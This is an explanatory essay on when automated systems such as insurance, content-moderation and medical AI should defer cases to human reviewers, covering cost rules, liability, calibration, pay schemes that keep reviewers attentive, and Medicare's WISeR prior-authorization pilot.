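# Who pays when AI systems defer to people, and what that does to reliability

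## When a system should hand a case to a person, and how the answer depends on who pays

An automated system defers when it passes a case to a person, who then decides it or gives advice. Insurers, content platforms and operators of driverless taxis use software to settle the cases in which its confidence is high, and send the rest to people. Different parties often pay for those people's time, wait for the decision, and bear the loss when the software decides alone and gets it wrong. Whoever chooses how often to defer seldom bears the full expense, delay and loss.

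Take a small claim. A traveller's suitcase comes off the belt with a cracked shell, and the traveller asks a travel insurer for $200. Software reads the receipt and the photographs. It can pay, refuse, or pass the claim to an employee, the reviewer. A wrong payment costs the insurer $200, and a wrong refusal costs the traveller the same. (An economist might object that a wrong payment is partly a transfer, since the money ends up in a customer's pocket. The usual arithmetic of deferral ignores this and counts the harm to whoever is left short.)

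### The cost rule

The standard rule for when the software should pass the claim on comes from *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), in which C. K. Chow worked out when a pattern-recognition machine should decline to classify an input. The technical literature calls this the reject option. The machine should decline when the expected loss from its best guess exceeds a fixed loss from declining. When the two losses are equal, both choices are equally good, as *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) notes. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two classes. If the loss from declining is a fifth of the loss from an error, the machine answers only when one class has a probability above 80%, so it answers whether that probability is 88% or 96%.

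Chow's price was a single number. When the alternative to a guess is a human being, it helps to take the price apart:

- *p* is the chance that the software's own decision on this case is wrong.
- *L*, the error loss, is the harm done by one wrong decision, whoever bears it.
- *c*, the review cost, is the labour cost of one human review.
- *w*, the waiting cost, is what the delay costs those affected while the case waits for a person.
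- *q*, the reviewer error rate, is the chance that the reviewer decides a deferred case wrongly.

Deciding alone costs *pL* on average. Deferring costs *c* and *w* for certain, and *qL* on top, because reviewers make mistakes too. Deferring is therefore cheaper when *c* + *w* + *qL* is less than *pL*, and dividing through by *L* gives the rule. Defer when

*p* > (*c* + *w*)/*L* + *q*

The right-hand side is the cutoff, expressed as a chance of error. Engineers usually work with the confidence threshold instead, which is one minus the cutoff. A system defers when its confidence falls below this threshold, so a high cutoff means a low threshold and few deferrals.

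Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, prove a version of this rule that includes reviewer error, and they don't claim it is new. The proof is that total cost is a sum over cases, so taking the cheaper action in each case gives the lowest total. The rule doesn't aim for zero errors. It allows residual errors, those that remain after both the software and the reviewer have done their part, wherever catching them would cost more than the errors do.

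Because *q* stands outside the fraction, deferral would help only where the reviewer errs less often than the software, even if reviews were free and instant. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment that comes close to this limiting case, since it scored accuracy and put no price on anyone's time. Laypeople judged statements true or false, and OpenAI's GPT-4o estimated the probability that each was true. People alone got 68.9% right, and people who saw the AI's estimate got 72.3%. Accuracy rose to 74.9% when the AI settled the statements it was confident about and people judged only the rest, about 1.6 points better than the AI alone. The paper then repeats the calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026. The best policy still sent some statements to people, but far fewer, and was only negligibly better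 than full automation. A professional fact-checker would presumably have a lower *q* than these participants, but the drop in referrals is consistent with the rule, since fewer cases clear the cutoff when *p* falls across the board and *q* stays the same.

Solving the rule for the review cost instead gives (*p* − *q*)*L* − *w* as the most a review can be worth. In *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026) derive the equivalent figure for a whole system with perfect reviewers, which is the error cost that deferral avoids divided by the deferral rate (the share of all cases that go to a person). A firm whose reviews cost more than this would do better to tune the software and let it decide every case.

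### Paying only part of the bill

So far one party has paid for everything. Suppose instead that the insurer, which sets the cutoff, bears only a fraction of each cost: *s_c* of the review cost, *s_w* of the waiting cost and *s_L* of the error loss. These fractions are its cost shares. Deciding alone now costs the insurer *s_L pL*, and deferring costs it *s_c c* + *s_w w* + *s_L qL*. Its private rule is to defer when

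*p* > (*s_c c* + *s_w w*)/(*s_L L*) + *q*

Only the ratios between the shares matter. An insurer that bears half of every cost picks the same cutoff as one that bears all of every cost, but uneven shares can shift the cutoff. The last term is unchanged because the formula assumes that the insurer bears the same share of a loss whether the software or the reviewer caused it. If the insurer had to pay for a reviewer's mistakes but not for software faults, that term would grow and deferral would look worse to the insurer.

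Suppose a review costs $5 (*c*), the wait costs $1 (*w*), a mistake costs $200 (*L*), and the reviewer is wrong 1% of the time (*q*). If all costs count, the cutoff is 6/200 plus 1%, or 4%, so the software should decide alone whenever its confidence is 96% or more. If the insurer pays for the review but not for the wait, and bears one fifth of the loss, the fraction becomes 5/40, and the insurer defers only when the software's chance of being wrong is above 13.5%. If the insurer bears the whole loss while others pay for the review and do the waiting, the fraction is zero. The insurer then defers whenever that chance is above 1%, the reviewer's own error rate, so it defers too often.

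| What the insurer bears | Defers above an error chance of | Confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Review, waiting and the whole loss | 4% | 96% |
| Review and one fifth of the loss | 13.5% | 86.5% |
| Review and the whole loss | 3.5% | 96.5% |
| The whole loss only | 1% | 99% |

When a claim has a 10% chance of error, the total expected cost is $20 if the software decides alone and $8 if it defers to a person. The insurer that bears a fifth of the loss expects to pay $4.00 if the software decides alone and $5.40 if it defers. The software therefore decides alone, which saves the insurer $1.40 but raises the total cost by $12. The insurer that bears only the loss makes the opposite mistake on a claim with a 2% chance of error. It defers because that lowers its own expected cost from $4 to $2, even though the total cost rises from $4 to $8.

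An insurer that pays for reviews and bears less than about 5% of the loss will never send a claim to a person. With two possible decisions, the software picks the likelier one, so its chance of being wrong, *p*, never exceeds 50%, and this insurer's cutoff for review is higher than that.

Doctors' behavior can also change abruptly when their share of the loss passes a threshold. Xiao (2026), in *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation*, models doctors on a platform who can either confirm an AI diagnosis quickly, with 90% accuracy, or make their own with more effort and 95% accuracy. When a misdiagnosis costs 2,000, doctors make their own diagnosis only if they bear more than 60% of that loss. The platform sets the share, and its own costs are lowest at 40%, so the doctors confirm the AI diagnosis. If the loss doubles, the threshold falls to 30%. Xiao chose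 the parameters so that both outcomes would appear, so the percentages illustrate the mechanism but are not empirical estimates. In the same model, the gap between the best policy for the platform and the best policy for society widens as errors become more serious.

In the suitcase claim, the two possible errors harm different people. The insurer bears the full loss from a wrong payment, while the traveller bears most of the loss from a wrong refusal. Yu and colleagues show how far apart the review cutoffs for two kinds of error can be, using a forecast of when river water will be dangerously warm for salmon. They count a missed warm day as 100 times as bad as having a person review a forecast, and a false alarm as three times as bad. With a perfect reviewer, a forecast of "safe" should go to a person if its chance of being wrong is above 1%, and a forecast of "warm" only if that chance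 is above 33%. If the insurer counts only its own losses, including one fifth of the loss from a wrong refusal, the same reasoning gives a cutoff of about 3% for proposed payments and about 17% for proposed refusals. (These differ slightly from the table because the reviewer can also make either error.) The insurer would therefore review doubtful payments but send out equally doubtful refusals unchecked, even if nobody there had decided to treat customers badly.

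The prediction is that, compared with a cutoff that counts all costs, systems defer too little where others bear the errors and too much where others pay for the reviews. Insurance, driverless taxis, content moderation and customer service divide the costs differently, so the prediction can be roughly tested. Outsiders can rarely observe *p* or *L*, so they can hope to check little more than the direction of the mistake. One symptom of excessive deferral is a reviewer who nearly always confirms the software. On claims with an error chance between 1% and 4%, for example, the software is right at least 96 times in 100.

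*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues more broadly that too little work is reviewed. The cost of automating a task is falling towards zero, while the cost of checking the result rises with the scarcity of experts, which rewards "unverified deployment". This gap alone does not show that anything has gone wrong, because a higher review cost *c* raises the right cutoff as well as the private one, and some work should go unchecked if checking is expensive enough. The argument also requires that the firm bear only part of the loss *L*. In the example, each extra dollar of review cost raises the right cutoff by half a percentage point, but it raises the private cutoff by two and a half points for the insurer that bears one fifth of the loss.

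### Negligence and strict liability

Liability law sets the default share of *L* that a firm bears, though contracts, reputation and customers' appeals also affect it. Under strict liability, a firm pays for all the harm it causes, however careful it was, so its share is one. Under negligence, its share is one if it took less care than the courts require and zero otherwise.

*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) explains that, in theory, strict liability and negligence both lead to the right amount of care. Under strict liability, the firm pays for both care and harm, so its costs match society's. Under negligence, the firm meets the standard of care to avoid paying for harm. A court applying strict liability has to observe only the harm, but a court applying negligence would have to work out that the cutoff should be 4% and then establish what cutoff the insurer's software used.

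Such a court would reason much as Chow does. According to Harvard's *Legal Theory* page on law and economics, Judge Learned Hand's 1947 opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing* uses the most common economic definition of negligence. Hand weighed the burden of a precaution against the probability of an injury multiplied by its size. A human review is a precaution with a burden of *c* + *w*, and it reduces the expected loss by (*p* − *q*)*L*. Comparing the two gives the cost rule again.

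In practice, a strictly liable firm may still bear much less than the whole loss. If only one in five wrongly refused travellers pursues the matter, the insurer bears one fifth of *L* on refusals. Shavell gives the textbook remedy of raising damages to offset the chance that the firm escapes liability, here to five times the harm. This doesn't help when a firm's assets are smaller than the harm it can cause, because the firm can't pay the damages. Liability insurance replaces the loss with a premium, which reflects the firm's care only as well as the liability insurer can observe it.

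Strict liability also doesn't change the other two shares. An insurer that pays its own reviewers and bears the whole loss has a cutoff of 3.5%, which is close enough. If someone else pays the reviewers, the insurer's cutoff is 1%, partly because it is fully liable for errors.

### Calibration

The rule uses *p*, but the software supplies a confidence figure. The two match only if the software is calibrated, meaning that it is right on 96% of the claims for which it reports 96% confidence. Suppose it reports 98% confidence on a batch of claims and gets 90% right. Under the 4% cutoff, it will decide all of them itself at an expected cost of $20 each, when using a reviewer would have cost $8 each. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for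 each class to address this. A firm with a sample of past cases and their correct answers can also correct the confidence figures directly, which is why Agarwal and colleagues regard calibration as a fairly weak requirement.

Correcting a system's confidence figures does not help when it reports much the same confidence for its right and wrong answers. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 clinical audits, each a question about a patient's record, and used each system's stated confidence to decide which answers a clinician should check. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate unaided, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach 76% reliability, clinicians had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's, because Sonnet 5's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones more sharply. Google's Gemini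 models reported 100% confidence on up to 73% of cases. One Gemini model used only five different confidence values and could meet the target only by sending every case to a person.

No clinicians took part in these tests. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time, so no cutoff could raise any system's accuracy above 90%. They warn that this rate may not stay constant, because the cases sent to reviewers are by design the difficult ones. A *q* measured on ordinary cases probably overstates reviewers' accuracy on these cases, and their accuracy also depends on how attentive they stay.

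High stakes make calibration harder. When *L* is a hundred times *c*, the cutoff lies near 1%, and a firm needs many past cases to tell a 1% chance of error from a 3% chance. In the salmon study, Yu and colleagues built an error estimator from six kinds of signal and fitted it on 1,195 days of data. It ranked risky days slightly better than the plain confidence figure, but it sent 44% of days to review, compared with 31% for the confidence figure. Its overall cost was also higher, equivalent to 0.567 reviews per day compared with 0.416.

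*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that finds out whether its answer was right only when it defers, because only then does an expert look. If the system overestimates its accuracy on some class of cases, it stops deferring them and no longer gets the evidence that would correct the estimate. The paper's remedy is to act on the lowest accuracy consistent with the evidence so far. This requires extra reviews early on. A firm that bears a small share of the loss has little reason to pay for them, so it may defer too little without knowing its error rate.

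### Too few reviewers

The rule treats *c* as a fixed fee, which suits a firm that buys reviews one at a time. But most firms employ a team of a certain size, and on a busy day each deferred case delays all the cases behind it. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, call the cost of that extra delay the shadow price of capacity, and it belongs in the numerator with *c* and *w*. If one more suitcase claim delays ten others, and each delay costs 50 cents, the effective cost of a review rises by $5 and the right cutoff goes from 4% to 6.5%. Software should therefore decide more cases alone during a surge. Saketos and colleagues derive the same pattern, with a cutoff that depends on the current backlog. In their simulations on medical exam questions, taking account of the queue made a large difference when cases piled up, but none while experts kept pace.

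In Xiao's model, the chance of a wait stays modest until reviewers are busy about 80% of the time, then climbs steeply. *Queue & AI* (2026) values the reviewer's minutes in the same way, by the waiting each one causes elsewhere, so a backlog leads to shorter reviews as well as fewer of them.

Surges cause the most trouble when the software itself has gone wrong. Wang and Rachev let its reliability drift, as happens when incoming cases no longer resemble those it learned from. Drift calls for lowering the cutoff to defer more cases, which conflicts with the need to raise it when there is a backlog. They find that past a certain combination of caseload and drift, no policy can keep errors within the safety standard without the queue growing forever.

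An insurer that pays for reviews and losses but not for delay keeps its 3.5% cutoff however long the queue gets, and travellers bear the longer wait. Yu and colleagues show that a fixed number of reviews is best used on the cases with the largest expected saving, and that each additional review saves no more than the one before.

### Doing nothing, or asking another machine

Some systems can also do nothing. A language model can reply that it does not know, and a platform can leave a reported post where it is. A system abstains when it declines to decide or answer, whether or not a person then takes over. If doing nothing costs *d*, the right choice is the option with the lowest cost among *pL*, *c* + *w* + *qL* and *d*, but the choice actually made again depends on who bears what share of *d*. An insurer that asks for one more document and lets the suitcase claim sit keeps the $200 in the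 meantime and pays no reviewer. The traveller bears the cost and has no refusal to appeal against.

A system can also try a second model before handing a case to a person. *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-Effective Human–AI Decision-Making* describes a system in which a small model answers first, a larger and more expensive one takes over when the small model's confidence is low, and a human expert gets the question only if the larger model's answer is still too uncertain. On general and medical exam questions, this system was more accurate and cost less than single models in most cases. It saves on *c* by sending fewer questions to the expert. The expert is left with the questions that neither model could settle, and *q* is likely to be higher on those than on ordinary cases.

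## What it costs to keep a reviewer attentive

A reviewer who approves whatever the software proposes is wrong as often as the software. In the cost rule, *q* then equals *p*, and deferral adds a wage and a delay without removing any errors. So a firm has to pay for attention as well as time. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argued in 2025 that attention becomes more expensive as software gets better, which they called the human-AI contracting paradox.

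### The wage

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) sets out a general version of the model. A person receives the AI's answer and chooses how hard to check it. Checking is tiring, the firm can't see how much the person does, and pay depends on whether the final answer is right. When the AI is nearly always right, a person who submits its answer without checking earns nearly full pay.

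The core of the argument needs only a little algebra. Suppose that checking a case costs the reviewer *e* in effort and always exposes an error if there is one. If an error slips through, the reviewer loses the wage for that case, *W*, and nothing more. A reviewer who checks ends up with *W* − *e*. One who doesn't check keeps the wage with probability 1 − *p*, and so expects (1 − *p*)*W*. Checking is worthwhile only if *pW* is at least *e*, which means

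*W* ≥ *e*/*p*

If a reviewer values the effort of checking a case at $1, the wage must be $5 a case when the software errs 20% of the time and $100 a case when it errs 1% of the time. At the 1% error rate, a reviewer paid $50 a case could save $1 of effort by skipping the check, at an expected loss of only 50 cents.

Even the $100 figure holds only if every missed error comes to light. If only one in five wrongly refused travellers complains, it rises to $500. Random audits don't solve the problem either, because most of them check cases the software got right, where a careful reviewer and an idle one look the same. Yin and colleagues prove that when pay rises in proportion to accuracy, with or without random spot checks, it must grow at least as fast as 1/*p* to sustain a given level of effort.

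Pay has to be so high because we assume a cap on what the reviewer can lose. If the firm could fine the reviewer $99 for each missed error, a wage of $1 would be enough, but few people would sign that contract. Paying by the batch is a milder way to raise the stakes. Suppose the reviewer is paid only if all 100 cases in a batch come out right. At a 1% error rate, someone who checks nothing has a 63% chance of losing the payment, so about $158, or $1.58 a case, is enough. But the same batch costs about $100 a case once the error rate falls to 0.01%, and a careful reviewer who makes one honest mistake loses the pay for all the other cases too. Yin and colleagues show that pay must grow without limit as errors become rarer under any rule that looks only at final accuracy, although the minimum they prove for the more elaborate rules grows much more slowly, with the logarithm of 1/*p*.

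Cachon says in Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* that the cost of motivating people to inspect AI output "can get quite high, especially as AI gets even better". Firms may respond by giving up on review, delaying adoption of the better system, or choosing a less reliable one that keeps reviewers attentive, according to a Knowledge at Wharton summary of the research. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) similarly found, in theory, that an employer who needs a person's effort is more likely to invest less in the AI's reliability. There is some evidence that people are less careful with better AI. In an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, described by Big Think, recruiters with high-quality AI spent less time on each résumé, followed the AI blindly and did worse than recruiters with lower-quality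 AI.

### A bonus for each caught error

Suppose the firm pays a bonus *B* for each error the reviewer catches. The reviewer will check a case when *pB* is at least *e*, so at a 1% error rate the bonus has to be $100, the same figure as before. But the firm now pays it on only one case in a hundred, so the average cost is $1 a case, which equals the cost of the effort. The impossibility proofs don't cover this bonus because it depends on whether the reviewer corrected a software error, which can't be determined from final accuracy alone.

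The firm must be able to verify catches, which for a disputed suitcase claim may take a second employee. It also has to penalize false alarms rather than simply not pay for them, because a reviewer who overruled every decision unread would still collect $100 on the one in a hundred that happened to be wrong. Each false alarm has to cost the reviewer slightly more than the effort of checking. The firm could pay a base wage of $1.01 a case and withhold it for each false alarm, which brings the average cost to about $2 a case, a fiftieth of the flat wage. But the reviewer's income would be erratic, because at a 1% error rate about one in twenty runs of 300 cases contains no errors.

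Yin and colleagues prefer to plant errors. The firm makes the software's answer wrong on a small random share of cases and pays a bonus when the reviewer corrects one. With errors in 5% of cases and a bonus of $20, the average cost is again $1 per case, however reliable the software becomes. Verification adds no cost because the firm already knows the right answer. The reviewer must not be able to tell planted errors from real ones, so they suggest reusing past mistakes that people have already corrected. In tests, the scheme cut the budget needed for a given statistical precision by roughly 80% on survey data and 70% on protein data. The reviewers in those tests were simulated and responded to money exactly as assumed in the model.

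### Attention is cheaper in a doubtful queue

Deferral changes the error rate a reviewer faces. Suppose software handles 1,000 claims and gets 10 wrong, and its confidence scores flag 40 claims that include 8 of the 10 errors. Keeping a reviewer attentive through all 1,000 claims costs $100 a case, or $100,000 in total. In the queue of 40, one claim in five is wrong, so the reviewer needs only $5 a case, or $200 in total, but two errors get through. If the firm widens the queue to 100 claims to catch a ninth error, the error rate in the queue drops to 9%, the pay rises to $11 for every case in it, and the total comes to about $1,100.

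A firm that keeps its cutoff fixed is largely protected from the paradox, because better software makes the queue shorter but leaves the claims in it as doubtful as before. If calibrated software defers only claims with more than a 4% chance of error, the flat wage never has to exceed $25. Knowledge at Wharton makes the related point that companies gain more from AI with predictable strengths and weaknesses than from AI that is equally reliable at everything. In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, people cut their effort when they saw a confident AI prediction, so a firm that sends reviewers cases the AI is confident about gets less attention for its money.

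The flat wage also gives a firm a new reason to defer too little, even if it bears the whole loss. Only $1 of the $100 compensates the reviewer for effort. The other $99 is a cost to the firm but a gain to the reviewer, so it should not count against deferral when the firm's and reviewer's costs and gains are added up. In the suitcase example, the right cutoff is 2% if the only review cost is $1 of effort. An insurer that has to pay *e*/*p* for each claim will find review worthwhile only above about 8%, where the wage is around $13. Under the bonus scheme, its cutoff would be about 2.5%.

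### Paying people to think

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, tested incentives on people who see the AI's advice and either accept it or solve the case themselves. In their model, a rational person accepts advice that is less accurate than their own judgement if the gap is smaller than the cost of effort divided by the stake (the reward for a right answer plus the penalty for a wrong one). If effort costs 1 cent and the stake is 10 cents, the person accepts advice that is up to 10 percentage points less accurate. A bonus for solving a case correctly without the AI removes this bias if it equals the cost of effort divided by the person's chance of being right. Someone who is right 80% of the time would need a bonus of 1.25 cents.

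The experiment had 180 participants, 60 in each of three groups. They had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images, and saw the AI's suggestion and its confidence for each one. All three pay schemes had the same maximum payout.

| Pay for a correct answer | AI advice accepted | Accuracy | Images finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6p | 50.5% | 64.3% | 25.4 |
| 3p, plus 3p for solving it alone | 13.0% | 63.2% | 26.9 |
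| 3p, plus 6p for solving it alone when AI confidence was low | 19.9% | 65.3% | 23.6 |

Both bonuses sharply cut acceptance of the AI's advice, by 1.59 and 1.34 standard deviations. Accuracy changed by only about a tenth of a standard deviation, in opposite directions for the two bonuses. The paper reports these differences as statistically significant on a weighted analysis, but with 60 people in a group, differences that small would ordinarily be hard to tell from chance. The targeted bonus helped most on the images where people tend to beat the AI, raising accuracy from 49.9% to 57.3%, a quarter of a standard deviation. It also slowed people down. Multiplying the averages gives about 15.4 right answers per person in the five minutes, compared with 16.3 without a bonus.

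Many participants gamed the flat bonus by choosing to solve an image alone and then entering the AI's answer. The rate was 45%, compared with 17% without a bonus and 32% with the targeted bonus. Both bonuses paid participants who chose to work alone and answered correctly, whether or not the AI had been wrong. A bonus only for catching the AI's errors would not have rewarded copying its answer.

### Rare errors and conscientious reviewers

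People also miss rare things when they are trying to find them, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) cites an earlier experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in half of the images, and 30% when they appeared in 1%. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work in which radiologists and airport security officers show similar patterns to novices, so training doesn't seem to cure the effect. This is another reason to give reviewers a queue of doubtful cases, and it suggests that even $100 a case might not buy a reviewer who catches everything.

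Still, many people check carefully for ordinary pay. The model can account for this by including *m*, the dollar value of the guilt or lost reputation a reviewer would suffer from letting an error through. The condition for checking becomes *p*(*W* + *m*) ≥ *e*. At a 1% error rate and a wage of $5, *m* has to be at least $95. Most radiologists would presumably put a missed cancer far above that, while an employee who wrongly refuses a claim for a cracked suitcase may not be much bothered. Pride in thorough work lowers *e* instead, and that effect doesn't fade as errors become rarer.

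Kunar and colleagues tested appeals of this kind on people without medical training. Signing a pledge to do their best reduced misses when participants searched for letters, but not when they searched mammograms for cancer. Stressing the medical importance of the task did reduce missed cancers. Telling participants, falsely, that they were missing about 40% of cancers also reduced misses but raised false alarms, and their ability to tell cancers from healthy tissue did not measurably change. Knowledge at Wharton asserts that professional norms alone can't sustain attention when AI rarely fails. The experiments support the weaker claim that norms help most where the reviewer can see why an error matters.

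Monitoring effort directly would also avoid the paradox, since the model assumes the firm can't see effort. A firm can use logs to catch someone who approves claims within seconds, but logs are much less useful for checking whether a busy reviewer is looking at the right thing. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) recorded the gaze, clicks and heart activity of 36 people overseeing an AI coding agent. Participants readily spotted faulty code when a check visibly failed, but they often missed silent defects and remained highly confident, sometimes after running generic checks that could not have revealed the problem.

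The best evidence that reviewers can stay attentive without high pay comes from planted test cases. Many countries require airports to insert fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags. Screeners get immediate feedback when they spot one, and in the US, those whose monthly score falls too low must retrain. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tried the method on students looking for rare letters on a screen, in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. In an eye-tracking experiment with 32 participants, planted targets raised the detection rate for real ones from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no bonus for finding them. The impression that targets were common mattered more than the feedback.

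Participants still missed about a quarter of the targets. In another of the experiments, 160 participants looked for two kinds of target. Detection improved more for kinds that appeared more often among the planted cases, and it did not improve for a kind that was never planted. An insurer that plants only forged receipts might expect its reviewers to catch more forgeries, but not more misread exchange rates.

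## Medicare's WISeR pilot: reviewers paid from refused claims

In the WISeR pilot run by Medicare, the US government's health insurance for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities, private companies decide in advance whether Medicare should pay for certain treatments. They earn a share of the savings when they refuse and the refusal stands, so a reviewer who catches an error by a company's software can cost the company money.

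The pilot brings prior authorization to traditional Medicare, which has rarely used it. Under prior authorization, which private insurers routinely require, a doctor asks the insurer to agree to pay for a treatment before giving it. In traditional Medicare, the government pays doctors directly. Most claims arrive after the treatment, and regional contractors check only a small percentage of them before paying, according to *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* notes wide agreement that prior authorization can reduce wasteful care, but it can also delay or block care that patients badly need.

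### How a request gets decided

The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model started on January 1, 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It will run until December 31, 2031, according to the *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare. The pilot covers 13 services that the government considers prone to fraud or misuse, such as epidural steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators, and skin substitutes for wounds. One technology company handles requests for these services in each state: Zyter in Arizona, Genzeon in New Jersey, Innovaccer in Ohio, Virtix Health in Washington, and Cohere Health and Humata Health in the other two.

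Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), the doctor sends the request with the patient's records, and the company normally has three days to answer, or two if a delay would endanger the patient. The company can use software on any request, but a clinician must review the request and confirm that it fails Medicare's existing coverage criteria before the company can refuse it. The guide does not require this for approvals.

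The software has to defer to a person on every refusal it proposes, however high its confidence, but the company can apparently let it approve requests alone. This makes sense if a wrong refusal does much more harm than a wrong approval, which is plausible when a wrong refusal leaves a patient in pain and a wrong approval means Medicare pays for one unnecessary injection.

A doctor whose request is refused can resubmit it any number of times and can ask to discuss it with a clinician who knows the specialty. The doctor can also give the treatment anyway, bill Medicare, and appeal when Medicare denies the claim. If the doctor never asks for approval, Medicare holds the claim until the company has reviewed the records, so the doctor risks not being paid for the treatment.

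### The payment formula

CMS works out the payment for a refusal in four steps. Take a treatment that usually costs Medicare $1,000. (The dollar amounts in this example are invented, and so is the discount, but the other percentages come from the guide.)

The $1,000 is the regional benchmark, which represents the spending a refusal averts. CMS calculates it by averaging Medicare's payments for visits that included the treatment, using the past year's claims in the state, and adjusting the result to current local rates. The benchmark excludes the patient's share of the bill but includes most other same-day items on the claim.

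CMS then discounts that amount by the share of claims for the treatment in that state that Medicare denied as medically unnecessary in 2025. The regular contractors were already making those savings, so the company gets no credit for them. If the share was 10%, $900 remains.

The company's payment rate is 25%, which gives $225. The American Hospital Association reported a lower rate of 10% to 20% of savings, and Courthouse News quoted "as much as 20%". CMS amended the payment method in December 2025, which may explain the difference.

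The last step is a quality multiplier, based on a score that reflects accuracy and timeliness. A company with at least 85% of the available points keeps the whole $225. One with 60% to 84% gets 95% of it, and one below 60% still gets 90%, or $202.50. In one line:

payment = benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

With minor exceptions, CMS pays the company only for refusing a first request, and only if the refusal stands. The company gets nothing if the doctor resubmits within 120 days and wins approval, or if an appeal leads Medicare to pay the claim. If CMS has already paid the company, it takes the money back. The company earns one payment for refusing the same request five times in that period and none for approving it. When a doctor treats first and bills later, the company earns the same percentage of the actual claim for denying it.

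### An approval and a refusal compared

Suppose handling a request costs the company $5, a clinician's review costs $30, and dealing with a resubmission, including a conversation with the doctor, costs $50. If the software approves the request without a clinician's review, the company loses $5. If a clinician confirms a refusal and it stands, the company earns $225 and spends $35, for a gain of $190. If the doctor resubmits and wins, the company spends $85 and earns nothing.

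With a 40% chance of reversal, a refusal is worth $80 to the company on average, which is $85 more than an approval. The two are equally good when the chance of reversal is about 71%. Above that, the company does better to approve. The break-even point depends heavily on the price of the treatment:

| Benchmark | Payment for a refusal that stands | Refusing pays unless the chance of reversal is above |
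|---|---|---|
| $200 | $45 | 16% |
| $1,000 | $225 | 71% |
| $10,000 | $2,250 | 97% |

A wrong refusal is reversed only if somebody contests it, so the chance of reversal differs from the chance that the refusal is wrong. Suppose a patient plainly qualifies for the $1,000 treatment, and any doctor who resubmits will win. A company that cared only about this payment would still gain by refusing if more than 29% of doctors would give up. For a $200 injection, more than 84% would have to give up. Doctors presumably try harder to overturn refusals of expensive procedures, where they have more to lose, which offsets some of the difference.

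In the cost rule's terms, the company bears the whole review cost *c* and, apart from the quality multiplier, none of the waiting cost *w*. Its share of the error loss *L* depends on the type of error. If it wrongly approves a treatment, Medicare loses $1,000 and the company forgoes $225. Its share is negative when it wrongly refuses a treatment and nobody contests the refusal, because the company collects $225 while the patient is harmed.

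In Texas, 62% of WISeR requests were approved at first and 84% after human review, according to a Washington Post analysis summarized by the American Academy of Sleep Medicine. It is unclear what the human review involved. If the 22-point increase came entirely from refusals that doctors got reversed, then 22 of every 38 initial refusals were reversed, or 58%.

At a benchmark of $1,000, 100 such requests would earn the company a profit of $860. It would lose $310 on the 62 approvals and $1,870 on the 22 reversals, and gain $3,040 on the 16 refusals that stood. If its clinicians had approved those 22 requests at the first review, the requests would have cost it $770 instead of $1,870, and its profit would have been $1,960. A company therefore has good reason to avoid wrong refusals that doctors will contest, but it earns most if it still makes the ones they won't contest.

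### Testing the two readings

Critics say the companies have a financial incentive to refuse. The Senate Finance Committee's *Resolution to Provide for Congressional Disapproval of CMMI WISeR Model* (2026), a background paper supporting repeal, makes this argument and adds that companies often meet the three-day deadline by refusing, which forces the doctor to resubmit and extends the delay. The payment formula supports the argument about incentives, since a company can earn money only by refusing. It gives less support to the idea that companies refuse in order to delay, because a refusal that ends in approval costs the company $80 more than approving at once. Delaying benefits the company only if enough doctors give up, or if the company is short of clinicians and badly wants to protect its timeliness score.

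The guide allows a company to refuse a request that contains technical errors or lacks sufficient information, and its list of conditions for payment doesn't exclude such refusals. The company could therefore earn $225 when a busy practice never sends a missing page, even if the patient met every medical criterion. CMS's shorter *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* describes payment as being for requests that fail the coverage criteria, so the agency may not intend to pay for paperwork refusals.

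In that document, CMS argues that the companies have reason to get decisions right the first time, because they must handle unlimited resubmissions at their own expense and can collect only one payment per patient for a given service. The Texas arithmetic supports this when doctors keep resubmitting. But resubmitting also takes the doctor's staff time, which neither CMS nor the company pays for.

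The limit of one payment is also fairly loose. Under the guide, a request counts as new if it comes from a different doctor or at least 120 days after the first decision. A company can apparently earn a second payment by refusing the same patient again. It can also keep the first payment if the patient's new request is approved after five months.

Recoupment after an appeal is an even weaker deterrent. Medicare allows an appeal only against a denied claim, and there is no claim unless the doctor has given the treatment. A patient who accepts the refusal and goes without treatment therefore cannot appeal, and the company keeps its payment. The quality multiplier also has little effect. In the example, the worst possible score lowers the break-even chance of reversal from 71% to 68%.

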